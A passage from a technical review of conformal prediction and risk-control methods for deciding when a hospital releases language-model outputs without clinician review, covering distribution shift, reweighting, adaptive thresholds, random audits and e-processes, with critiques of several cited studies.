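The median is a weak measure of harm because the experiment included every pair of subjects in both directions. If a threshold from an easy subject is too lenient for a hard one, the threshold from the hard subject is usually too cautious for the easy one, so even a large effect would leave the median close to 90%. The pairs far below the target are better evidence of harm. They show that a hospital could lose much of its protection by calibrating in one specialty and deploying in another, even if the average over all such moves looked acceptable.

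Languages show a similar pattern. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) calibrated one threshold on pooled text from many languages, with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was above the target in well-resourced languages and below it in hard ones. If more patients start writing in one of the hard languages, overall coverage will fall.

### Whether shift detectors predict the damage

A hospital might try to avoid these failures by monitoring its inputs and recalibrating when they change. That would work best if errors rose more under larger measured shifts.

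Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested conformal prediction under the shift caused by the COVID-19 pandemic. The models were gradient-boosted decision trees, not language models, and predicted details of supply-chain orders such as payment terms or the responsible sales office. Lee trained them on data from before February 2020, calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage on data from the following months, and tested them on orders placed after July 2020. Lee repeated the training 50 times for each of eight tasks.

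All eight tasks went through the same months of disruption, but coverage fell from 90.8% to 13.7% for payment terms and stayed at 99.9% for the sales office. Three tasks lost more than 70 percentage points, and the other five lost less than 20. In a comparison using only data from 2018 and 2019, the losses were 6 to 143 times smaller, so time alone does not explain the larger losses.

Lee then applied three standard shift detectors: a measure of the distance between two sets of data, a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones, and an index that credit-scoring firms use to monitor their models. All three detected a shift on all eight tasks, but their readings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage.

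With only eight tasks, that correlation is imprecise, and a true value of 0.7 would not be surprising. The stronger finding is that the detectors flagged a shift in every task, including the one that lost almost nothing. This is partly because each test set had at least 88,000 records, enough for the detectors to pick up tiny differences. Lee also counted any value of the credit-scoring index above 0.002 as a shift, although the usual cutoff is 0.1.

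A more basic reason to expect a weak link is that the detectors compare the data in general, while the error rate depends only on changes that affect the model's losses. The share of feature importance held by each model's top feature tracked the loss of coverage better, with a correlation of 0.83 across the eight tasks. In two of the three worst failures, that feature was a document number, and almost none of its values appeared in both the training and the test data. The correlation was only 0.43 for a small neural network, so this measure offers little help with language models.

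In tests on language models, Saeed and colleagues found that detectors based on confidence or on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) missed changes in how often each answer option was correct. Comparing counts of the models' predicted answers with the counts from calibration detected 95% to 99% of these changes.

They also found that distance from the calibration data was an unreliable sign of error. Some unfamiliar requests were easy, while the model gave confident wrong answers to some questions that closely resembled the calibration data. Using distance to choose among several thresholds for each input changed the results little.

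An alarm therefore gives the hospital a reason to label some recent notes, but it doesn't show how many errors have gone unreviewed. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the threshold still works.

### Model updates, live use and attacks

A provider's update can change both a model's answers and their scores. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared open models before and after preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose with all four training recipes, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed.

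Rescaling the probabilities with a fitted temperature removed most of the difference in calibration. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.016, so the scores ranked right and wrong answers about as well as before. This stage of training therefore acted much like a lower temperature. An old threshold would probably have released more wrong answers after the update, and recalibration would probably have recovered most of the loss. This evidence is indirect because the experiment compared confidence levels and did not carry a calibrated threshold from one version to the next.

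*Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, reusing a threshold after an update lowers the coverage guarantee by at most the sum of two terms, one for each version of the model. Each term is at most of the order of the square root of that version's training error. If each term were 5 percentage points, a 90% guarantee would fall to 80%. A hospital that uses a commercial model can't calculate these terms, and the actual loss of coverage could be much smaller than the bound.

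Salem and colleagues tested a changed prompt more directly. They report that their method, which sets separate thresholds for groups of questions, needed recalibration to restore its guarantees after the prompt changed, but held up without it when they reduced the model's numerical precision. This is consistent with Doula and Mühlhäuser's results, which gave weaker evidence that precision has an effect.

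Most of the measured shifts are changes in inference settings, subject, dataset, question mix or answer options, on tasks with short answers that a computer can grade. Most of the models were small and open. None of these experiments followed a deferral threshold through months of live use or a provider's replacement of a commercial model. Kotte's experiment with dated news articles comes closest to testing language models over time, but the articles come from a fixed benchmark, and the result may include failures unrelated to the dates. Lee's data cover a real disruption but don't involve language models.

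None of these studies measured concept shift separately either, since none changed the standard for a correct answer while keeping the inputs and outputs fixed. The closest evidence on deliberate attacks is still Rahman and colleagues' work on hidden instructions, which applies only to the attackers they simulated.

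## Correcting the threshold by reweighting the calibration data

The thresholds in those experiments failed because they suited the calibration cases but not the later ones. A hospital that knows how its mix of notes has changed can correct for this by weighting some calibration notes more heavily than others.

### Weighted conformal risk control

The *likelihood ratio weight* w(x) of a note x is how much more probable the note is in deployment than in calibration. In the earlier example, easy notes fell from 90% to 50% of the total and hard notes rose from 10% to 50%. An easy note therefore has a weight of 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56, and a hard note has a weight of 0.50/0.10, or 5. When a new note x arrives, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose

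λ̂(x) = the smallest λ for which (Σ w(Xᵢ) · Lᵢ(λ) + w(x) · B) / (Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α

Here Xᵢ is the text of the i-th calibration note, Lᵢ(λ) is its loss, and the sums run over all n calibration notes. If no λ satisfies the inequality, the hospital defers. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 calibration notes, 900 easy and 100 hard, so the weights add up to 1,000. At the old threshold, it would release 18 wrong easy lists and 20 wrong hard ones. The plain average is 3.8%, but the weighted total is 18 × 0.56 + 20 × 5 = 110, or 11%, which is the true error rate in deployment. To meet a 5% target, the hospital must raise the threshold until the weighted total is at most 49.5 if the new note is easy and 45.25 if it is hard. For example, it could release 8 wrong easy lists and 9 wrong hard ones if the new note is easy, but only 8 of each if it is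 hard.

Only the step of the proof that uses exchangeability changes. For any collection of n + 1 notes with their right answers, the probability of an arrangement in which note j arrived last is the product of all n + 1 calibration probabilities, multiplied by w(Xⱼ). The product is the same for every j, so the chance that note j is the new one is its weight divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. The new note's expected loss at λ′ is therefore a weighted average, and λ′ is now the smallest threshold that keeps this average at or below α.

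The bound holds at any sample size with nothing added to α, provided the notes are independent, the weights are correct and the shift is purely a covariate shift. If the chance of a correct list for a given text also changed, the weight would have to depend on the right answer, which nobody knows when the note arrives.

Under this formula, notes of a kind that barely occurred in calibration also go to a clinician. With these 1,000 notes and a 5% target, the term w(x) · B alone is too large to meet the target once w(x) exceeds about 53, so the hospital defers the note whatever its score.

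If the weights have a known maximum, the hospital can use one threshold for every note. It multiplies each loss by its weight and applies the ordinary rule, with B multiplied by that maximum. In the example, the weighted total can then be at most 45.05. The hospital must know the true scale of the weights to use this version, whereas λ̂(x) doesn't change if every weight is multiplied by the same constant.

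### Effective sample size

Unequal weights waste data. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size in the example is 1,000²/2,778, or 360. If the losses were unrelated to the weights, the weighted average of 1,000 losses would vary from one calibration set to the next about as much as an unweighted average of 360 losses.

The joint rate varies more across calibration sets than it would with 360 equally weighted notes, because most errors occur on the heavily weighted notes. At a 5% joint rate, 360 equally weighted notes would give a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. If errors on easy and hard notes fall in proportion as the threshold rises, the weighted rule has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 notes without a shift. The average over calibration sets is still at most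 5%, but the rate for a single calibration set can exceed 5% by more than it would without the shift.

The loss is much worse when calibration contains few notes of the kind that has become common. If only 10 of the 1,000 notes were hard, each hard note would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40. When a hard note arrived, the hospital could choose only a threshold that released no wrong hard lists from the calibration set and at most four wrong easy ones.

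Weighting also weakens high-probability guarantees. A weighted loss in the original example can reach 5, so the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 notes and δ = 10% grows from 3.4 to 17 percentage points. The hospital would do better to thin the calibration set, keeping every hard note and a random ninth of the easy ones. That leaves about 200 notes with the same mix as deployment, so the hospital can use the exact binomial test without weights, which allows up to five released errors.

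### Estimating the weights

In practice, nobody hands the hospital the weights. The standard method is to train a classifier to tell calibration notes from deployment notes, which requires no labels for the deployment notes. If p(x) is the estimated probability that note x comes from deployment, then

w(x) = p(x)/(1 − p(x)) × (number of calibration notes)/(number of deployment notes)

If 100 of 1,000 calibration notes and 500 of 1,000 deployment notes are hard, a good classifier gives a hard note a 5/6 chance of coming from deployment. The note's weight is the corresponding odds, 5 to 1.

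Real notes do not come marked as easy or hard, and a classifier that reads the full text may find differences that have nothing to do with errors. If the hospital's software starts printing a new footer on every page, the classifier can separate old notes from new ones perfectly. It then gives the calibration notes weights near zero and the new notes very large weights, so the hospital defers everything, even though the footer has no effect on the model's accuracy. The hospital could hide the footer from the classifier, but if it also hid something that does affect accuracy, such as the length of the drug list, the classifier would miss the real shift.

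Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. Suppose the classifier's weights imply that 25% of new notes are hard when the true share is 50%. If errors on both kinds of note fall in proportion as the threshold rises, the hospital will choose a threshold with a joint error rate of about 8.5% instead of 5%. More generally, if the hospital estimates the weights from separate notes, the expected loss can exceed α by at most B times the total variation distance between the real deployment distribution and the one the weights imply. The hospital cannot observe that distance. Angelopoulos and colleagues left estimated weights to future work.

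Weighting the inputs cannot correct for concept shift. In the earlier example of drugs taken only when needed, every weight is 1, so the threshold stays the same. The hospital can instead have clinicians relabel the old notes under the new rule, but only if it knows the rule has changed.

### A version for language inputs

Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate these weights from raw text. Their method, *domain-shift-aware conformal prediction*, makes two changes:

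1. The classifier works on a 384-number embedding of each question instead of the text itself.
2. The weight of the new case is replaced by M, the largest weight of any calibration case.

The second change prevents a single huge weight from forcing the system to list every possible answer, and it gives one threshold for a whole batch of new questions. However, it removes a useful safeguard for deferral. A note of an unfamiliar kind, with a true weight of 200, would be treated as if its weight were M, and the hospital might release its list without human review.

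If the weights are right and no new case has a weight above M, the rule is at least as cautious as the exact weighted rule, so coverage is at least 90%. The bound that Lin and colleagues prove can be much looser, because the shortfall it allows depends on how much the scores' distribution varies between questions, even when the weights are exactly right. In a two-group case like the easy and hard notes, a total variation distance of 0.3 between the groups' scores would lower the guaranteed coverage from 90% to about 60%.

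Across the pairs of exam subjects described earlier, reweighting gave every model higher median coverage than ordinary conformal prediction did, and coverage far below 90% was less common. The gains were largest for the pairs where the ordinary method had done worst. The prediction sets grew modestly. Results were similar with two other embedding models and two other classifiers.

Lin and colleagues take the pattern of gains as evidence that the method responds to the shift and does not simply enlarge every set. The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because enlarging every set would also help most where coverage was lowest, since coverage already close to 100% has almost no room to rise. Comparing the method with ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter target would have separated the two explanations, but their main baseline was ordinary conformal prediction at the same target.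 They also tested only multiple-choice questions, so the results do not show how many free-text outputs a hospital would have to defer.

### Weights fixed in advance

Farinhas and colleagues avoid estimating likelihood ratios. In *non-exchangeable conformal risk control*, the operator gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, according to how relevant the case is likely to be. The new case always has a weight of 1, and the threshold is the smallest λ for which

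(Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(λ) + B) / (Σ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α

For losses between 0 and B, the expected loss is then at most

α + B · Σ wᵢ · TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (Σ wⱼ + 1)

Z is the sequence of all n + 1 cases, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the i-th case and the new case swapped. The bound holds under any shift, including concept shift, but the operator seldom knows the size of the added term. If the cases are exchangeable, the added term is zero for any choice of weights.

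For data that drift over time, a natural choice is weights that shrink by a constant factor with age, with 0.99 for the latest note, 0.99² for the one before, and so on. Suppose the notes are independent and each step back in time adds at most 0.0001 to the total variation distance from the new note. With 10,000 equally weighted notes, the added term could reach 100 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. With weights that shrink by a factor of 0.99, the term is at most 2 points, so a 5% target guarantees an expected loss of at most 7%.

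Giving older notes less weight limits the effective sample size. With a factor of 0.99, it never exceeds 199, however many notes the hospital collects. The weights add up to less than 99, so B/(Σ wᵢ + 1) is always above 1% when B = 1. A hospital with a 1% target would therefore have to defer everything unless it used a factor closer to 1.

Farinhas and colleagues tested the 0.99 factor on artificial data with 2,000 cases in time order. Each case had up to ten labels, the loss was the share of true labels that the prediction set missed, and the target was 20%. Averaged over ten trials, the losses were:

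| Change over time | Ordinary rule | Recency weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Two sudden changes | 24.6% | 19.6% |
| Gradual drift | 22.5% | 18.2% |

On real data about electricity transfers between two Australian states, the ordinary rule exceeded its 5% target during a noisy period, while the weighted rule stayed close to it.

In both experiments, the correct answer for each case became available before the next case arrived, and half of the past cases went into the calibration set. Recency weights can help little if the newest labelled note is a year old, so a hospital that wants to use them has to keep labelling new notes.

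The weights can also depend on similarity to the new case, but the added term must then account for the weights' dependence on the data. Farinhas and colleagues tried this on question answering, measuring similarity between embeddings. With a 30% target, the weighted and unweighted rules both had an average loss of 30%, and weighting reduced the average prediction set from 24.6 answers to 23.0. The calibration and test questions came from random splits, so the result shows a gain in efficiency but does not test protection against a shift.

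### Preparing for a list of possible changes

As with the pipeline changes discussed earlier, a hospital that can list the changes it expects can use the most cautious of the thresholds for those changes. Doula and Mühlhäuser measured what this costs for prediction sets, using their twelve configurations and again deploying at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Averaged over eight models, the results for a 90% target were:

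| Benchmark | Options per set, calibrated in the deployment configuration | Options per set, most cautious threshold | Coverage, most cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 7.5 | 92% |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 2.1 | 91% |
| DBPedia-14 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 92% |
| MobileActions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 91% |

Using the highest of the twelve thresholds for protection changed little here because the deployment temperature, 0.5, usually needed one of the most cautious thresholds anyway. At a higher temperature, the same threshold would probably have produced much larger sets. The increase in set size also varied between models. For Gemma 2 2B on DBPedia-14, the average set grew from 3.5 options to 6.0.

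Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to infer the current configuration from the model's probabilities and use the highest threshold among the plausible configurations. This produced even larger sets, with 8.6 options on MMLU-Pro, because the method has to divide the permitted error between identifying the configuration and covering the right answer.

The same approach works for a change in the mix of notes. If the hospital expects between 10% and 50% of notes to be hard but can't be more precise, it can compute the weighted threshold for several shares in that range and use the highest threshold. The bound then holds for every share it tried. Neither version protects against a change that is missing from the list.

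*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies risk control to the choice of prompt. The operator lists candidate prompts, uses labelled data to compute a high-probability upper bound on the risk of each, and keeps those whose bound is below the target. The guarantee covers every prompt kept, because the statistical test accounts for choosing among the candidates. This avoids the problem that arises when, for example, a hospital keeps rewriting its prompt until the calibration results look good. The risk can be the average loss, a measure of the worst cases, or a difference between groups of users.

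Zollo and colleagues study distribution shift using an example close to the running case, in which a hospital wants a model to summarise clinical notes. It has notes with human-written summaries from another hospital, and recent notes of its own without summaries, which may include more cases of flu or heat exhaustion depending on the season. They extend some of their bounds to this setting using both sets of notes, assuming that the two hospitals differ only by a covariate shift. They also require that nobody changes the model without the operator's knowledge, a condition that a silent update by a commercial provider would violate.

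### Weights from the model's own probabilities

When the shift comes from replacing the model, the hospital may be able to calculate the weights without a classifier. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so the hospital can calculate the likelihood ratio between the new model and the old one for each recorded output.

Suppose the old model writes the right list for a certain note 80% of the time and one particular wrong list 20% of the time. The new model writes the right list 60% of the time and the same wrong list 40% of the time. The right list then has a weight of 60/80 = 0.75 and the wrong one a weight of 40/20 = 2. If clinicians have labelled 100 of the old model's outputs for such notes and found 20 wrong, the weighted error rate is 20 × 2/100 = 40%, which gives the hospital an estimate of the new model's error rate without labelling any of the new model's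 outputs.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights to decide how far a new model may depart from an old one whose risk is known to be acceptable. The method caps the new model's probability for each output at β times the old model's probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. As β increases, the result moves from nearly the old model to the new one. To produce an output, the system can draw one from the new model and compute its likelihood ratio. If the ratio is at most β, the system accepts the output. If the ratio is higher, it accepts the output with probability β divided by the ratio, and draws again if it rejects it. With β = 1.5, an output that is three times as likely under the new model as under the old one is accepted half the time.

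The procedure tries values of β from small to large. It stops when the weighted average loss, including an allowance for the unseen case, exceeds α, and uses the last value that passed. Raising β can increase or decrease the loss, so the ordinary proof does not apply. The expected loss is instead at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced by another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%.

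The guarantee requires that the old model's risk is at most α, that the inputs keep the same distribution, and that the operator can compute both models' probabilities. The last condition rules out many commercial models. Even when the operator can compute these probabilities, their ratios can become extreme for long outputs because they multiply across tokens. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely under the new model, the whole output is about 130 times as likely. The exact weights also take too long to compute after several rounds of updates, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in their experiments.

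Those experiments differ considerably from work with clinical notes. In one, a 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on designing biological molecules. Without the method, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the problem's constraints, while the method kept the rate under control. The paper also tests medical question answering, but that test uses a separate method for non-monotone losses and does not involve a change of model.

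### A claim of validity under distribution shift

*Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, September 2025) presents UniCR, a framework that decides when a language model should refuse to answer. UniCR combines several signals, such as token probabilities, agreement between samples and support from retrieved documents, into an estimated probability that the answer is right, and lets the model answer only when that probability is above a threshold. According to the abstract, the approach "remains valid under distribution shift".

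A threshold set from calibration data alone cannot limit errors under every shift unless it is set so high that every question is refused, because the cases that arrive next could all be wrong answers with scores above it. Both of UniCR's threshold rules use a held-out calibration set. One picks the threshold that lets the most questions be answered while keeping the share of wrong answers within the error budget. This is tuning by hand, which tends to exceed the budget even without a shift. The other is conformal risk control, which needs exchangeable losses. It uses the joint loss, which counts wrong answers as a share of all cases, although Oehri and colleagues describe the budget as a limit on errors among answered cases.

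If the estimated probability that an answer is correct were exactly right for every input, answering only when it exceeds 95% would keep errors among the answered cases to at most 5% under any covariate shift. But a calibration set can show only that the estimates are right on average over groups of cases, and a new mix of cases can change those averages.

Oehri and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold from the scores of the wrong calibration answers. This rule is stricter than taking a quantile of the losses, though they treat the two as equivalent. For example, it can let through at most 5% of the *wrong* answers. That limit still holds if the model's overall error rate rises, provided the wrong answers keep the same distribution of scores. This condition may well fail with the easy and hard notes, because wrong lists for hard notes may score higher than wrong lists for easy ones.

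For any other shift, UniCR, like the other methods in this section, would need either likelihood ratio weights and inputs that overlap with the calibration data, a list of the changes to expect, or a known limit on the size of the shift. Combining more signals may make the scores rank errors better, but it does not provide any of these.

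## Updating the threshold and auditing released outputs during deployment

A hospital that can't foresee how its notes will change can still collect new labels and adjust the threshold during deployment. But routine review labels only the deferred lists, so it can't measure the joint error rate, which counts only errors among the released lists. If the model starts making confident mistakes about a new drug, those lists will be released without review, and the review queue will look the same as before.

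### Random audits of released outputs

To find these errors, clinicians can audit a random share of the released lists. Suppose the hospital audits each one with a known probability π, using a random draw that ignores the list's content. Then

estimated joint error rate = errors found in audits / (π × number of notes)

Each released error is audited with probability π and counts as 1/π errors if audited, so it contributes 1 on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how the notes have changed. On a day with 1,000 notes and 600 releases, a 5% audit rate means about 30 audits. If auditors find two errors, the estimate is 40 released errors, or 4% of all notes and 6.7% of released lists. Finding one error instead of two would halve the estimate, so one day's figure is very rough.

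The audit rate can vary, for example from 20% just above the threshold to 2% at the top of the range. The hospital must then divide each error it finds by the probability that the list containing it was audited, and every released list must have some chance of an audit. Complaints and clinicians' hunches can also reveal errors, but the hospital can't scale those up in this way because it doesn't know how likely they were to be found.

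A run of audits without an error gives an upper limit on the selective error rate. If that rate were 1%, the chance of 299 clean audits would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 clean audits put a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% on the rate. At 30 audits a day, that takes ten days. If one audit finds an error, the hospital needs 473 audits in total to reach the same limit. A limit of 5% requires 59 clean audits, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. The limit applies to the average rate over the whole period, so the rate may be higher by the end of it. If auditors overlook errors, the calculated limit will be too low.

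Audits also make recalibration possible. The hospital in the earlier example, which recalibrated only on reviewed notes, would have found about 45 of the 450 errors by auditing a tenth of the 5,000 released lists. It could then have estimated the joint error rate at any threshold by weighting each audited list by 10 and each deferred list by 1.

### Adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive conformal inference*, or ACI, moves the threshold after every case. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced it in 2021 for prediction sets. For a rule that releases when the score is above λ, the update is

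λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is 1 if the hospital released a wrong list for case t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.01 and α = 5%, each wrong list released raises the threshold by 0.0095, and every other case lowers it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when the hospital releases a wrong list without review in one case in 20.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T cases,

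λ_{T+1} − λ₁ = γ(Σ ℓₜ − αT)

so the average loss is exactly α + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁)/(γT). The threshold rises only after a released error, and the hospital releases a list only when λ is below its score, which is at most 1. The threshold therefore never exceeds 1 + γ(1 − α), and

average loss ≤ α + (1 + γ(1 − α) − λ₁)/(γT)

This holds for every sequence of cases, exchangeable or not. If the hospital starts at λ₁ = 0.80, its errors can exceed 5% of its notes by at most 21. Its average error rate is therefore at most 7.1% after 1,000 notes and 5.2% after 10,000.

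Those extra errors can all come at once. Suppose the threshold is at 0.80 when the model starts producing only wrong lists, each with a score of 0.99. The hospital releases 20 wrong lists in a row before the threshold reaches 0.99. If 1,600 cases without an error had first lowered the threshold to 0, the hospital would release 105 in a row. The long-run average stays close to 5% in both cases because the earlier correct lists offset the burst. A larger step size shortens the burst but makes the threshold swing more in ordinary use.

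The hospital can keep the threshold from falling below 0 without weakening the bound, but it must let the threshold rise above 1. If the threshold were capped at 1, a single deferral would lower it to 0.9995, and the hospital would then release a wrong list with a score of 0.9999. That error would raise the threshold only back to 1, so if such lists kept arriving, the hospital would release every second one.

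ACI also requires ℓₜ for every released list. If the hospital audits each list at random with probability π, it can replace ℓₜ with 1/π when an audit finds an error and 0 otherwise, which equals ℓₜ on average. At a 5% audit rate, each error found raises the threshold by about 0.2, but audits find only one in 20 errors on average. The bound then holds for the expected average, and the allowance grows from 21 errors to about 40.

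ACI controls the joint rate, so the selective rate can be much higher. Khosravi and Huo (2026) tested ACI on eight question-answering benchmarks in *Conformal Selective Acting* and counted it as failing on all of them because they measured the selective rate. On medical exam questions with a 20% target, ACI released 75.2% of answers, and 23.2% of those were wrong, which is the selective rate. Multiplying the two percentages gives a joint rate of 17.4% of all questions, which is within the target. The joint rate calculated this way is at or below the target on every benchmark, although on two of them the model already met the target without deferring anything.

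### The sign error in Kotte's online tests

Kotte also tested ACI, but the paper prints the update with the opposite sign:

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − ℓₜ)

The system releases when the score is at least λ, so this update makes it less cautious after an error. The sign is the same in the main text, the pseudocode and the theorem. Under this rule, errors lead to more releases and deferrals to further deferrals, so the threshold tends to move to one end of its range.

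The results suggest that the code used the same incorrect sign. In one run, a model calibrated on news text was applied to about 1,300 social media posts with a 10% target. ACI deferred 1% of the outputs, and the average loss among the rest was 53%. With the correct sign and no ceiling on the threshold, the joint loss could not have exceeded about 18%. Average deferral across the 16 transfers also fell from 59% to 26% as the step size increased, although base risks of 40% or more required more deferral.

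Kotte reports that ACI missed its target in 14 of the 16 transfers at every step size, but on data in its original order it reduced the share of configurations above the target from 60% to 4%. Both tests used the wrong sign, so neither result is good evidence about adaptive methods until someone repeats them with the correct one. The transfer tests would still be a poor test of ACI, because they measured the selective rate.

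### Evidence that a hospital can check at any time

A hospital that wants to avoid bursts needs evidence about the threshold it is using now. If it runs the exact binomial test every morning and releases outputs as soon as the test passes, a bad threshold gets repeated chances to pass by luck. An *e-process* limits the total chance of such a false pass, however often the hospital checks.

It uses the same idea as Kotte's betting test. The hospital starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that at least 5% of the lists above a certain threshold are wrong. With a bet size b, it multiplies its wealth after each list by

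1 − b(L − α)

where L is 1 for a wrong list and 0 for a correct one. With b = 0.5, a correct list multiplies the wealth by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525. If exactly 5% of lists are wrong, the average factor is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, so the game is fair. If more are wrong, the hospital loses on average.

*Ville's inequality* states that in a fair or losing game of this kind, the wealth ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. To see why, suppose the hospital stops as soon as its wealth reaches 10. Its expected wealth is still at most 1. If the chance of reaching 10 were more than 10%, the expected wealth would be more than 1, which is a contradiction. The hospital can therefore approve the threshold whenever the wealth reaches 10, with at most a 10% chance of approving a bad one:

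| Lists checked | Latest results | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.00 |
| 60 | 60 correct | 4.40 |
| 61 | 1 wrong | 2.31 |
| 121 | 60 correct | 10.16 |

Without the error, 94 lists would have been enough. A single binomial test with a sample size fixed in advance needs 45, so being able to check the results at any time roughly doubles the number of lists required.

The inequality applies as long as each new list has at least a 5% chance of being wrong, given everything that came before. If the first 100 lists are safe and later ones are not, the wealth can correctly reach 10, but the approval can then stop being valid.

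### Conformal Selective Acting

Ziyu Xu, Nikos Karampatziakis and Paul Mineiro used e-processes for risk control in 2024. Their active method also chooses which cases to label within a budget, and corrects for that choice with the same kind of weights used for random audits. It bounds the joint rate, the share of all cases that end in a released error, at all times. When Khosravi and Huo ran a version of it on artificial data with a 10% target, the joint rate was 4.2%, but 14.7% of the released outputs were wrong. In 2026, Bror Hultberg, Dave Zachariah and António Ribeiro published an anytime-valid version of conformal risk control itself.

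*Conformal Selective Acting* (May 2026) applies e-processes to the selective rate for models that an organisation runs itself and keeps training on its own data. Each of 15 candidate thresholds has its own e-process, which the system updates after every case that threshold would have released, whether or not the case was released. With δ = 10%, a threshold passes when the wealth of its e-process reaches 150. The system uses the most lenient threshold that has passed, and defers every case until one passes.

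The bet equals the average of α − L so far, divided by (1 − α)², up to a maximum, so it grows with the evidence. For a 5% target with no errors, the bet is only 0.055, and each correct list increases the wealth by 0.28%. A threshold then needs about 1,800 error-free lists to pass. It would need 193 with the largest bet that the method allows, and 98 with one binomial test that uses the same correction for 15 thresholds. The formula delays passing less at looser targets, and at 20% about 83 error-free lists are enough.

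Khosravi and Huo tested eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics at six targets from 5% to 30%, with ten runs for each combination. They found no violations in the 480 runs. The system released 52.7% of answers on average when they chose a target for each benchmark that let some rival methods release answers too. At a 5% target, it released nothing on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, it released 71.7% of answers, and 2.6% of those were wrong.

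Each run consisted of 30 shuffled passes through the same questions. GSM8K supplied 1,055 questions, so under the printed formula a single pass would not have been enough to approve any threshold at a 5% target. Repeating the questions provides enough updates but no additional evidence about new questions. Violations were counted only after the first 500 releases, although the method's stated purpose is to prevent early clusters of failures.

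Five further experiments used 10,300 newly generated answers from models that continued training between batches of questions. Khosravi and Huo again found no violations, at targets between 15% and 40%. But they shuffled the answers for each pass, which mixed outputs from early and late versions of the model and hid much of the drift. In the mathematics experiment, they also allowed for the theorem's margin above the target, so they did not count a violation when the running error rate reached 57.7% in at least one run with a 40% target.

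The hardest tests put the questions in unfavourable orders, such as easy ones first. The system had no violations in 160 runs, but it released nothing in nine of the 16 settings.

The guarantee assumes that the error rate rises as the threshold becomes more lenient, and that a threshold that is safe now stays safe. The basic version of the method never revokes an approved threshold, so the system keeps using that threshold even if the model later deteriorates. The second assumption can fail even in ordinary training. In the mathematics experiment, the most lenient safe threshold became stricter after three of the seven model updates.

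A second version withdraws every approval at fixed times and starts again. Khosravi and Huo suggest doing this every 1,000 to 2,000 cases under moderate shift, and estimate that a new approval takes 100 to 400 cases. At a 5% target, however, a new approval using the bet as printed takes at least 1,800 error-free lists, so the hospital would spend most or all of its time in full review.

### When the correctness signal arrives

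Khosravi and Huo assume that a program called the *verifier* labels each answer as right or wrong. In their motivating example, a hospital checks answers against rules about doses, contraindications and citations. The algorithm decides whether to release each answer and only then runs the verifier.

If the hospital can run these rules in time, it should run them first and hold back every answer that fails. No flagged answer would then reach a patient's record, and the hospital wouldn't need a threshold to control flagged errors. Simple checks are usually fast enough. On mathematics problems, the check took 59 microseconds, compared with about 17 seconds for the model to write an answer. But the verifier in these experiments compared answers with an answer key, which doesn't exist for a new patient's note.

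The method is more useful when the signal comes later, for example from an audit or a pharmacist's phone call. Khosravi and Huo prove that the e-processes remain valid if the system checks only a random share π of cases and weights each result by 1/π. The expected time to approve a threshold then grows by a factor of up to 1/π. They tested this on mathematics problems with a 40% target:

| Share of answers checked | Cases before first approval | Answers released | Runs with a violation |
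|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 92.8% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 86.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 70.6% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 46.7% | 6 of 20 |

The final error rate averaged below 40% at every audit rate, but the running rate was less reliable with fewer checks.

### What feedback can guarantee under arbitrary shift

Kotte argues that feedback on released outputs alone can't guarantee error control when the data may change in any way. The system must decide whether to release an output before it learns the label, so an adversary can make the first released output wrong. The running error rate among released outputs is then 100%. If a system must keep this rate at or below α at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability that it ever releases an output can therefore be at most δ.

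The argument applies equally against *full feedback* (labels for deferred outputs as well as released ones), which Kotte concludes is the solution. The adversary can still make the next released output wrong even if every earlier case has a label.

Kotte's own monitor illustrates this. For each threshold, it averages the losses of all past cases that scored above it, released or not, and adds a margin. It releases a new output only if the total is at most α. With a single candidate threshold and n past cases, the margin is

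√(v · (2 ln(1/δ) + ln(v/25))) / n, where v = n/4 + 25

With δ = 10% and a 10% target, the margin falls below 10% after 212 cases, so the monitor releases nothing until then. If those cases were all correct and every later one is wrong, the monitor releases case 213 and then stops, because the average plus the margin has gone back above 10%. The only released output is wrong, so the error rate among released outputs is 100%.

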